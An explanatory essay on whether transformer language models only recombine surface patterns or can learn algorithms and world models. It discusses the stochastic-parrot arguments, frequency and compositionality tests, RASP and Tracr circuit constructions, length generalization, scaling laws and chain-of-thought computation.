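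Sikka and Sikka anticipate part of this reply. They doubt that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate text, escape the limit, though they call this an intuition that they intend to examine more rigorously. One reason they give is that each pass still has the same bounded complexity. That would matter only if the task could not be divided into small steps, and any task that a computer can perform already consists of small steps. They also grant that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" than one. An agent that calls the same model a thousand times, passing its notes from one call to the next, is hard to distinguish from such a group.

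Their other reason, which has some merit, is that models have too few tokens available. They cite an experiment at Apple with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. At several tokens per move, it would not fit even in a context of a million tokens. But this problem comes from the length of the answer, and a network with ten times as many layers would have it too. An agent that can write and run code could instead print all the moves with a program of about ten lines.

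## The view that language models recombine surface patterns of text

Some critics think that a language model's computation concerns only wording. In their view, a model learns patterns in which words go together, stores them in its weights during training, and writes by recombining them. Adding layers would not answer this criticism. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the view with an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable, and a 2021 paper on the risks of large models introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot". In a later version of the view, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and three co-authors compare models to libraries and markets.

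People who hold this view make at least three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first, about training data, is that text alone cannot teach meaning. The second, about the weights, is that a network trained to predict the next word learns only statistics about words. The third, about behaviour, is that models fail when the wording changes or the task is rare. For example, a network might contain a detailed model of how chess pieces move, contrary to the second claim, and still be unable to pick out a bishop on a table, or still blunder in unusual positions.

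### The octopus on the telegraph line

In the story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics. After listening for a long time, he can predict how B will answer A. Then he cuts the cable and replies in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, he can only send the sort of praise B used to send. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, he has nothing useful to offer.

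Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, built this story on a definition. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

that pairs expressions from a set $E$ with communicative intents from a set $I$, the purposes for which people use those expressions. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it, and intents concern things outside language, such as the window that someone wants open. The octopus receives only members of $E$, so he cannot learn which intents go with them. More listening would not help, because the missing half of each pair never travels down the cable.

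Given the definition, this is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much the octopus can do without meaning in this sense. Bender and Koller grant that models learn a useful reflection of meaning, such as which words resemble each other. But they argue that people constantly say new things, so an octopus who kept up the deception would have to memorize infinitely many replies. He could instead learn a procedure for producing them. An induction head, for instance, can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens with a fixed set of weights. Similarly, an octopus who had worked out from the islanders' messages how ropes, weights and distances constrain each other might be able to improve a new catapult, even if he could not pick a coconut out of a pile.

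Bender and Koller also argued that sums such as three plus five were beyond any pure language model, a forecast that soon failed. They had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. GPT-3 appeared the same year as their paper, trained only to predict text, and OpenAI reported that it added two-digit numbers without error when the prompt included worked examples. The model had learned more from text alone than they expected. This does not refute their argument about reference, because a model can add and still be unable to tell three coconuts from five.

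Bender and Koller similarly argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program running, should not be able to work out what a program does. Colleagues objected that published code includes unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output. Bender and Koller accepted that these tests offer partial grounding, but only to a learner whose developers had equipped it to recognize them. Ordinary text also contains many comparable pairs, such as worked sums and questions with their answers, and a network gets better at predicting the second half of a pair by using the first.

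The argument also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller limit it to systems trained only to predict strings, and allow that a model could learn some meaning from photographs or from tasks with labeled answers. Developers now train most chatbots on human ratings of their replies as well, and many models also learn from images.

### Parrots and library catalogues

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They argue that readers supply the coherence, because people normally use language with someone who has intentions and so imagine such a person behind any fluent text. As an example, they reprint several questions and answers about the Wagner group, a Russian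 mercenary force, in which GPT-3 gives the group's leader a detailed career.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that generated text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the reader's mind or a model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This reason is relevant to intent, and perhaps to the reader's mind, but it has no clear bearing on whether the network has modelled what its training text describes, which is the part of the conclusion that matters most for what a forward pass can do.

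Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also describe the models as dependent on human text, but drop the suggestion that the result is haphazard. They argue that large models condense the written record and let people rearrange it. They compare this condensing to a market price, which reduces what millions of buyers and sellers know to one number and loses most of the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues expect the models to be most accurate on situations common in the training data and least accurate on rare or new ones, and deny that making models larger will turn them into intelligent agents.

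Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* traces part of this view to the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik. Children discover causal relations that nobody has told them about by acting on the world and seeing what happens, whereas a language model has only a fixed summary of what other people found out and wrote down. This contrast fits a model that only answers questions, but it fits less well when a model runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, even though its weights don't change.

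The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of Gopnik's co-authors, gives the most technical version of this view in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of symbols, fitted to a large body of text. A prompt restricts the distribution to texts that begin with it, and the reply is a random draw from that restricted distribution. Most prompts have never occurred before, so the model can't rely on counts of what followed them and has to treat different contexts as similar. Statisticians call this smoothing, and attention does some of it. Shalizi concludes that models are not reasoning or planning systems, even if they appear to be.

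Whether a language model only recombines surface patterns depends on which contexts it treats as similar. "Ana had three coins and got four more" shares few words with "after a gift of four, on top of her earlier three, Ana counted her money", but both lead to seven. Replacing "got four more" with "gave two away" keeps most of the wording and changes the answer to one. A network that groups contexts by the situation they describe has represented that situation, even though this can still be called smoothing. Whether the models reason depends on their internal workings, although Shalizi remarks that the case for viewing them as cultural technologies does not.

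His later work with Farrell, *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), says more about a transformer's internals. They write that its layers form increasingly complex representations of the data, which are often obscure, and some of which may correspond to no human concept. They still regard the model as a compressed summary of text and still expect it to have trouble with rare cases. But a summary built from layers of abstraction is very different from stitched-together phrases, and their account leaves open whether some of the abstractions are about the world.

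### What next-word training rewards

The phrase "it only predicts the next word" often carries the whole argument. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a careful version of it on WBUR's *Brainwaves*. Next-word training, she explained, teaches a system the structure of language and of what people are likely to say, whereas a good deal more goes on in a human brain. For a text of $T$ tokens, the training lowers the quantity

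$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

which shrinks as the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The formula does not mention how the network arrives at those probabilities. Suppose the text reads "328 times 7/5, plus 31, is". A stored table of sums raises the probability of "490.2" only if this sum occurred before, while a procedure for multiplying raises it for every sum. Both lower the total, and training keeps whichever its small adjustments happen to reach. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues took apart show both outcomes, a lookup table with one layer and a copying procedure with two.

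The training objective still matters, because it adds up errors over the whole training text. A pattern that accounts for one token in a hundred million hardly changes the total, however badly the model predicts it. Farrell and Shalizi point out that any statistical model trained for good average performance gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. A pattern's frequency should therefore affect how accurately a network predicts it, even if the network has learned general procedures.

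Defenders of the surface view can reply that a model's success on familiar text does not show which mechanism produced it, since a lookup table and a procedure give the same answers there. For example, Bender and Koller cite Niven and Kao's work on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When Niven and Kao added copies of the test items with one part negated, so that cue words no longer gave away the answer, BERT's accuracy fell to chance. A fair test therefore has to keep the task the same and change the wording or the frequency.

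### Ciphers, sentences and common answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran many such tests on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Autoregression is the prediction of each word from the words before it. They chose tasks with one correct answer, where probability should make no difference, and found that GPT-4's accuracy changed considerably with how common the task, the input or the answer was in ordinary text.

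| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in a 13-letter shift cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12, though both are equally easy for a program to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered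 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Bayes' rule offers a way to understand these errors:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto p(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})\; p(\text{answer})$$

Suppose the network's decoding favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by three to one, but the wrong one is ten times as common in text. Multiplying the two ratios makes the wrong sentence more likely, by ten to three. If the decoding were exact, it would give every wrong sentence a weight of zero, and frequency would not matter. An effect of frequency therefore suggests that the network calculates imprecisely and relies on how common a sentence is where the calculation leaves uncertainty.

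The lower figures also count against the strict parrot view. GPT-4 correctly reversed 53 percent of word lists when the correct answer was an improbable sequence. A system that could only reuse strings from its training data would get almost none of these right, so GPT-4 must have had some procedure for reversing a list, even if an unreliable one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that next-word training leaves traces in a model's behaviour, and that people should judge models as a distinct kind of system. Shalizi borrows their phrase when he writes that all appearance of reasoning in models consists of "embers of autoregression", but their data don't support a claim that strong.

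GPT-4 is now several generations old. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group repeated many of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had optimized for reasoning. The model did substantially better than earlier ones on many of the tests, but it was still more accurate on common material than on rare material. OpenAI has since replaced o1 too, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. Still, the comparison suggests that training for reasoning shrinks the effect without removing its cause, as one would expect if next-word prediction remains part of the training.

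### Multiplication, step by step

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) varied the number of steps in a problem, rather than frequency as McCoy and colleagues did. They used multiplication, logic puzzles about the occupants of a row of houses, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. For each problem they drew a graph of the intermediate results. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, one computes 7 × 9 = 63, keeps the 3 and carries the 6, then computes 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Larger problems have deeper and wider graphs.

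Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right, and that its accuracy approached zero as the numbers grew longer. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Neither teaching it to write out its working nor extending the training to 420,000 steps helped with the larger problems.

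Dziri and colleagues propose that models match pieces of a new calculation to pieces they met in training. Two findings support this. Parts of the calculation graph had appeared in the training data more often for problems the model solved than for those it missed. Also, 82.3 percent of the model's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size absent from the training data, had a mistake in the written steps. They suspect that the model had memorized the answers from its earlier training.

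Both findings allow other explanations. Practice on a step would also improve a network that was learning a procedure. When a right answer follows faulty working, the layers may have computed it in a way that the written steps do not record. Dziri and colleagues could not check this because OpenAI did not give them access to the activations (the numbers inside the network), so they describe part of their evidence as a correlation. Some of the shortcuts they identified are also valid arithmetic. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model that uses this has learned something about numbers rather than wording.

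They add a mathematical argument. If each of $n$ independent steps goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and errors rarely cancel, the chance of a correct result is at most about

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each step of a calculation has a 1 percent chance of error, a 100-step calculation succeeds about 37 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.01 percent, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people, and a system that checks its work can do better by correcting its errors. Compounding errors explain why long calculations are hard for any system that makes mistakes, but they cannot show that the mistakes come from surface processing.

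### Altered word problems and taller towers

Two studies from Apple ran similar tests on newer models. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy varied from version to version and usually fell when the numbers changed, although the strongest models lost little. Adding an irrelevant fact lowered accuracy more, by up to 65 percent depending on the model. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had after picking 44, then 58, then twice the first number, and mentioned that five of the last batch were small. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five.

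The mistake with the kiwis looks like surface processing, because a number in the final clause of a school problem is nearly always used in the calculation. Pupils make the same mistake for the same reason. The result shows that these models relied on this pattern, but they may also have represented the fruit.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Towers of Hanoi and a river crossing in which some travellers may not be left with others. The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit.

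Alex Lawsen pointed out that the study penalised models for failing to solve the river crossing with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, which is impossible. He also argued that the longest Towers of Hanoi solutions exceeded the output limit. These objections don't explain every failure, because the models already failed at Hanoi with ten discs, which takes only 1,023 moves and would have fitted within the limit. One comparison in the study favours the surface view. A model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi, which appears in many textbooks, but went wrong after a handful in the less familiar river crossing.

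Later results make the general prediction about novelty harder to defend. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems written for that year's contest. Their success shows that next-word training, followed by further training, can produce systems that solve difficult problems they have not seen before. Calling this recombination requires counting methods of proof among the recombined pieces. The models produced long reasoning over many passes, so the results don't measure what one pass can do.

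### What evidence from inside would count

Further tests of behaviour are unlikely to settle whether a model's weights hold a procedure or a stock of patterns, because a model with enough patterns can answer correctly without a procedure, and wrong answers can come from a procedure that is unreliable. Suppose that in a story Ana puts a key in a drawer and Ben then moves it to a box. A model that answers "box" when asked where the key is may have tracked the key, or it may have picked the last container mentioned.

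Researchers could look in the residual stream for a direction along which the vector varies with the key's location, across many stories told in different words. Finding one would not be enough, since the decoding tool might compute the location itself from traces of the words. A stronger test is to change the vector along that direction during the forward pass, from "box" to "drawer", without changing the text. If the model then answers "drawer", and also changes its answers about which container is empty and where Ana should look, it was using a representation of the scene. The evidence would be stronger if the same change also worked in stories unlike any in the training data.

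The surface view would gain support if no such direction existed, or if changing it made no difference. It would also gain support if each phrasing of the question depended on its own cues, so that no single change moved all the answers together. A model may well use a general procedure for common operations and separate tricks for others. Researchers have run experiments like this on small networks trained on board games, and have traced the circuits that larger models use for arithmetic.

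None of these experiments could settle Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. Bender and Koller rejected the objection that a network's internal representations might be meanings, because such representations have no interpretation in terms of anything outside language. In their view, even a network with a perfect internal map of the islands would need some connection to the islands themselves, through images, actions or people's reactions, for its words to refer to them.

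## The view that a simple architecture can hold a complex learned system

A third view starts from the contrast between a model's short code and its enormous number of weights, which determine what a forward pass does with a text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights would fill 1.6 terabytes at one byte each, while the file that defines the network needs perhaps tens of kilobytes. People who hold this view think a list of operations reveals little about a model's abilities, just as a processor's instruction set reveals little about the programs it will run.

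The argument depends on training as well as size, since random weights take up as much space as trained ones. Training rewards good predictions, and because people write about things that happen, a network can often predict their text better if it represents those things. In a public conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the example of the end of a detective novel, where the detective announces who committed the crime. Sutskever argued that a model which predicts the name well must have understood the story.

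In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that critics who call a model "just" a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped it with what it does now. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either. Alexander adds that the brain seems to learn largely by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but the child is still adding. He thinks the same is true of a network trained on tokens, and cites Anthropic research which found that its model Claude places line breaks by a kind of geometrical calculation.

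The analogy shows that one cannot infer the mechanism from the training objective. But the same point counts against inferring a model of the world from good prediction, and Alexander says only that the inner workings "probably" look like such a model. The view still needs evidence that a few dozen layers can carry out real algorithms and that training finds them.

### Sorting a list in two layers

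*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position, like the residual stream. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. To move information between positions, a program first uses "select", which applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions, and then "aggregate", which averages the values at the selected positions. Together, these two instructions correspond to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat a layer as often as a text requires. A programmer can therefore work out from a RASP program how many layers and heads are enough to run it.

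Weiss and colleagues stopped short of producing the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does so. It reserves separate entries of the residual stream for each variable, then fills in the attention and MLP matrices without any training. One of their examples sorts a list of different numbers. Slightly adapted, and with "selector_width" counting the positions that a test has selected, it reads:

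```
is_less = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank    = selector_width(is_less)
match   = select(rank, indices, ==)
result  = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

One way to sort the list 7, 2, 5 is to count, for each number, how many others are smaller. That count is the number's position in the sorted list, with positions numbered from 0. Nothing is smaller than 2, so it belongs in position 0.

The first attention layer has to compare every pair of numbers. Each possible number has its own entry in the vector, so the query and key matrices can together hold a table that gives a pair a score of 1 if the key's number is smaller than the query's, and 0 otherwise. They also give a score of 1 to the token that marks the start of the sequence. Tracr then multiplies all scores by 100. After the softmax, the start token and the smaller numbers share the weight almost exactly equally, and the rest get practically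 none.

Attention computes averages, whereas the program needs a count. Tracr solves this by giving the start token a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0. If $w$ numbers are smaller, the head delivers

$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

and the MLP recovers the count as $w = 1/x - 1$. In the second layer, each position's query is its own index and each key is the count just computed. Position 0 therefore attends to the number whose count is 0 and copies it. The second MLP does nothing.

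| Position | Number | First head delivers | First MLP computes | Second head copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 7 |

This network works without future masking, because the output at the first position depends on numbers that come later. Tracr compiles it for a fixed set of numbers and a maximum length, and within those limits the same weights sort every list. With 50 possible numbers, there are about 37 quadrillion lists of ten different numbers, and the network can sort them without storing any of them.

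Compiled programs show what weights can do, but a trained network may solve the same task differently. Weiss and colleagues trained small transformers on eight tasks, with as many layers and heads as their RASP programs required. The best of four runs on each task reached 96 to 100 percent accuracy. Removing a layer lowered accuracy at reversing a sequence from 99.9 to 23.1 percent, so the program gave a good estimate of what the network needed for that task. Sorting, however, still worked with a single layer. The task had few distinct symbols, and the network apparently counted each one and used the counts to decide which symbol belonged at each position, a method similar to bucket sort.

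Lindner and colleagues saw a smaller difference of this kind when they compressed their sorting network into a narrower residual stream and trained only the compression. The network still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored the target position as the size of one number instead of using a separate entry for each position.

RASP also leaves out much of what language models do. Its attention either selects a position or ignores it, and its programs return definite answers instead of probabilities. Neither group expects anyone to write a language model this way. The examples show that attention and MLPs can execute algorithms people already understand, but the claim about language models is about a system nobody knows how to write down.

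### Why universal approximation is a weak argument

A more general theorem bears on whether a transformer can hold a complex system, though it may not settle the question. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences of vectors to sequences of vectors, as closely as one likes, if the inputs stay within a bounded range. Each layer needs only two attention heads, which use vectors of one entry, and an MLP with four units.

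The number of layers, however, has no limit. The proof rounds every input number to a grid with steps of width $\delta$. A series of attention layers then gives each position a number that is different for every possible sequence, so that the "I" in "I am happy" and the "I" in "I am Bob" end up distinct. Finally, a long series of MLPs assigns the right output to each of these numbers. For $n$ tokens with vectors of $d$ entries, this takes on the order of

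$$n\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{dn}$$

layers. Even with ten tokens, one entry per vector and steps of a tenth, the formula gives 100 billion. Yun and colleagues show that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, when nothing is known about the function except that it is continuous. They also doubt that practical transformers, whose depth is fixed, can separate contexts exactly as their construction does.

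The theorem shows that suitable weights exist in some network, perhaps one far too large to build, but not that training would find them. Because the network can be that large, the theorem is compatible with the circuit results, which concern a fixed number of layers. Similar results hold for other kinds of network. Mathematicians proved decades ago that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. The network in the proof is a lookup table with an entry for every possible input, so the theorem is also consistent with the view that models only memorize.

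### What training finds easily

Transformers can fail to learn a task even when weights that would solve it exist. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Researchers who train transformers on parity find that they fail to learn it, although the same networks reliably learn majority, the task of deciding whether more than half the bits are 1.

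Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, explain the difference by sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function $f$ on a string $x$ of $N$ bits is the number of single bits whose change would alter the answer:

$$s(x,f) = \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped}) \,\}$$

Flipping any one of a string's $N$ bits changes its parity, but a single flip can change the majority only if the string is almost evenly balanced. When an attention head averages 1,000 bits, one flip changes the average by 0.001. To compute parity from that average, the MLP's output has to switch at every such step, which is 1,000 times as the average goes from 0 to 1. To compute majority, it has to switch only once, at one half.

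Kövér and colleagues proved that, for long enough strings, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many strings of low sensitivity. Parity has no such strings, so random initialization has zero probability of producing weights that compute it. Their experiments suggest that this bias toward low sensitivity persists through training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) adds that any weights that compute parity lie in a very steep part of the loss landscape, where tiny changes stop them from computing it, and that this part gets steeper as the strings get longer.

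These results again concern the limit of long inputs. The theorem also rules out learning even the seemingly trivial task of reporting the first bit of a long enough string. It assumes normalization without the small constant that practical networks add to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, a transformer cannot compute even majority with a fixed margin of confidence at all lengths.

Testing on inputs longer than those in training gives a more practical measure. A network that has stored its training examples should fail on longer inputs, while one that has learned the right procedure might still work. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained ordinary transformers from scratch on seven tasks.

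| Task | Trained up to length | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | 60 | nearly perfect up to length 150 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | 10 | median accuracy of 50% at length 60 |
| Copy a list without repeats | 40 | perfect at length 50 |
| Sort a list | 35 | strong at length 50 |
| Copy a string of only two symbols | various | fails |
| Add two numbers | various | no better than chance with 5 more tokens |
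| Parity | various | no better than chance with 5 more tokens |

Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern with RASP-L, a version of RASP that leaves out operations they expect to be hard to learn, such as dividing a position number by two. They conjecture that a transformer tends to work on longer inputs than it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task and no shorter program fits the training data. An induction head is enough to copy a list without repeats, because each symbol has only one earlier occurrence to match. In a string of only two symbols, every symbol has many matches, so the network has to track its exact position.

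Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to find ways to make hard tasks easier. Addition is awkward for a model that writes from left to right, because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last. They labeled the digits with letters to mark their positions and had the model write the answer backwards. Most models trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible chains of carries. With the answer in normal order, models failed the same test until the researchers changed the training data so that long carries appeared as often as short ones. The network then handled longer sums in normal order too. Its operations had not changed, so in this case the failure had come from the data.

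Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues counts against a simple memorization account. They trained a network to say whether all of 20 bits were 1, using only examples in which the last five bits were 1. The network could have fitted this data perfectly while ignoring those five bits. When test examples included a 0 among them, the network still answered correctly every time. They argue that checking every position is simpler for a transformer than learning to exclude the last five, because a single attention head can attend to a 0 wherever it occurs. They conclude that researchers should think of a transformer as a program defined for inputs of every length.

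That is close to the view of Sutskever and Alexander, but for small networks trained on one task each. The theory behind it is also incomplete, because the conjecture has been proved only in a version for an idealized learner, which doesn't cover ordinary training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the proof. The learner picks one of the simplest transformers, by a particular measure, among all those that give correct answers up to half the maximum length. For certain tasks, the transformer it picks also works at full length once the maximum is large enough.

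Even so, the theory predicts experimental results fairly well. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers learn to handle longer inputs on some TC0 tasks but not others, and the differences track whether the task can be expressed in C-RASP, a formal relative of RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive framework known to its authors, but notes that the framework does not specify how many training examples are needed or how long they must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proved that no computable formula can give the required length for C-RASP programs in general. A more restricted set of programs, which matches what fixed-precision transformers can express, has an exponential bound.

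*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program for a task is necessarily easy to learn. A small network might find such a program more or less by luck, but a large one with random weights probably starts with a great many computations mixed together. This objection is reasonable and matters more for language models, and the experiments with small networks don't resolve it.

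### The same operations with more weights and more data

Families of models built to the same design provide evidence at a larger scale. In 2020, OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Only the largest added two-digit numbers without error, while the version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right. Each layer performs the same kinds of operations in both models, although the larger one has more layers.

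Scaling laws describe such differences with a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction error per token, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. More parameters and more data both reduce the error, with diminishing returns, toward a floor of 1.69. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a model with more parameters has to be trained on fewer tokens.

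DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives an error of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent and Gopher scored 60 percent. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are narrower. Someone who compared only the code and the number of operations per token would have expected Gopher to be the stronger model.

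This is good evidence that the operations alone do not determine what a model can do. It is much weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because the formula has no term for how the model makes its predictions. A learner that only memorizes can produce a similar curve, as Marcus Hutter showed in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). Suppose the most common fact makes up a certain share of all text, the second a quarter of that share, the third a ninth, and so on. After $n$ examples, a learner that stores every fact it sees will know roughly the $\sqrt{n}$ most common ones, and the facts it lacks will make up about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the text. Its error therefore follows a smooth power law, falling to about a tenth with a hundred times as much data, although it has learned no general rule.

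### What else improves prediction

Critics can therefore accept the points about weights and scale and still deny that good prediction requires an organized model of the world, because memorizing text also improves prediction. Language models memorize a lot. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1 percent of its training text, and found that larger models in the same family memorized more.

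There are about $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so no model can memorize all their sums, and a model that added such numbers reliably would need some procedure. A model can only store a person's date of birth, because no procedure exists for computing it. A large model presumably contains both procedures and stored facts.

A third possibility lies between these and is harder to rule out. A network might use many narrow rules, each covering part of a task. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which transformers learned parity by such a shortcut, with an MLP that had memorized which totals are even and which are odd. Although adding up the bits is a general step, the memorized list is finite, and nothing ensures that the network is right about totals beyond it. The RASP-L conjecture gives reason to expect similar failures, since a shorter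 program that happens to fit the training data will displace the correct one. Zhou and colleagues saw this when a network they had trained to count, using sequences of only one length, did not generalize to any other length.

The same reply applies to the detective novel. A reader of hundreds of them may suspect the helpful doctor because he has appeared in every chapter and nobody has questioned him. That guess is right more often than a random choice among the guests, and it doesn't require following the clues. A model could learn many such patterns in the genre, and each would raise the probability it assigns to the correct name. Following the clues would raise that probability further, by an amount that depends on how often they point to someone the patterns would miss and on whether training produces weights that let the model follow them.

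## The view that capability comes from many passes, not one

A model trying to solve a detective novel can spread the work over many forward passes. It can list the suspects, note where each was at midnight and cross off those with an alibi, and every note becomes input for later passes. Researchers who take this view regard a pass as one step of a longer computation. They accept that a single pass has limits, but think a model can get past them by writing text and reading it back.

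In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a 2024 conversation on the forum LessWrong, habryka and dxu compared a pass with a brief moment of human thought. habryka could imagine a model searching through possibilities over a whole reply, but had trouble imagining this within one pass. dxu answered that a human brain can also do only a finite amount of computation in half a second, so people's general reasoning must come from recurrence, in which the result of one moment feeds into the next. habryka agreed that text gives a language model enough recurrence for long reasoning, but doubted that models learn to use it in training.

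### Keeping a written record of the cups

In the five-cup example, a model that must answer at once needs more layers as the list of swaps gets longer. A model can avoid this by writing down the arrangement after every swap.

| Swap | Places exchanged | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 1 and 5 | E C A D B |

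When the model writes the last line, one attention head retrieves the line above it, another retrieves the third swap from the prompt, and an MLP looks up the resulting arrangement. Five cups have 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps, so the lookup table has 1,200 entries however long the list of swaps is. The same few layers can therefore compute every line.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth, because after each written token, the next pass can use all its layers for the next step. If each arrangement is a single token, a four-layer network has passed the record through 256 layers in sequence by the end of 64 swaps. This takes time, because the 64 passes must run one after another. Each result also has to fit in the tokens the network writes. One of 120 arrangements takes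 just under 7 bits, well within the 17 or so that a token can carry, but a chess position would take many tokens.

### What a given number of written tokens allows

Li and colleagues turned the idea into a general theorem about circuits. The transformer writes the output of each gate as one token. The vector for each position records what kind of gate comes next and where its inputs are, attention fetches their values, and the MLP computes AND, OR or NOT. For the circuit "(not $x$) and $y$", with both inputs equal to 1, the model writes 0 for the NOT gate and then 0 for the AND gate. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore evaluate any circuit of $T$ gates in $T$ steps, however deep the circuit is.

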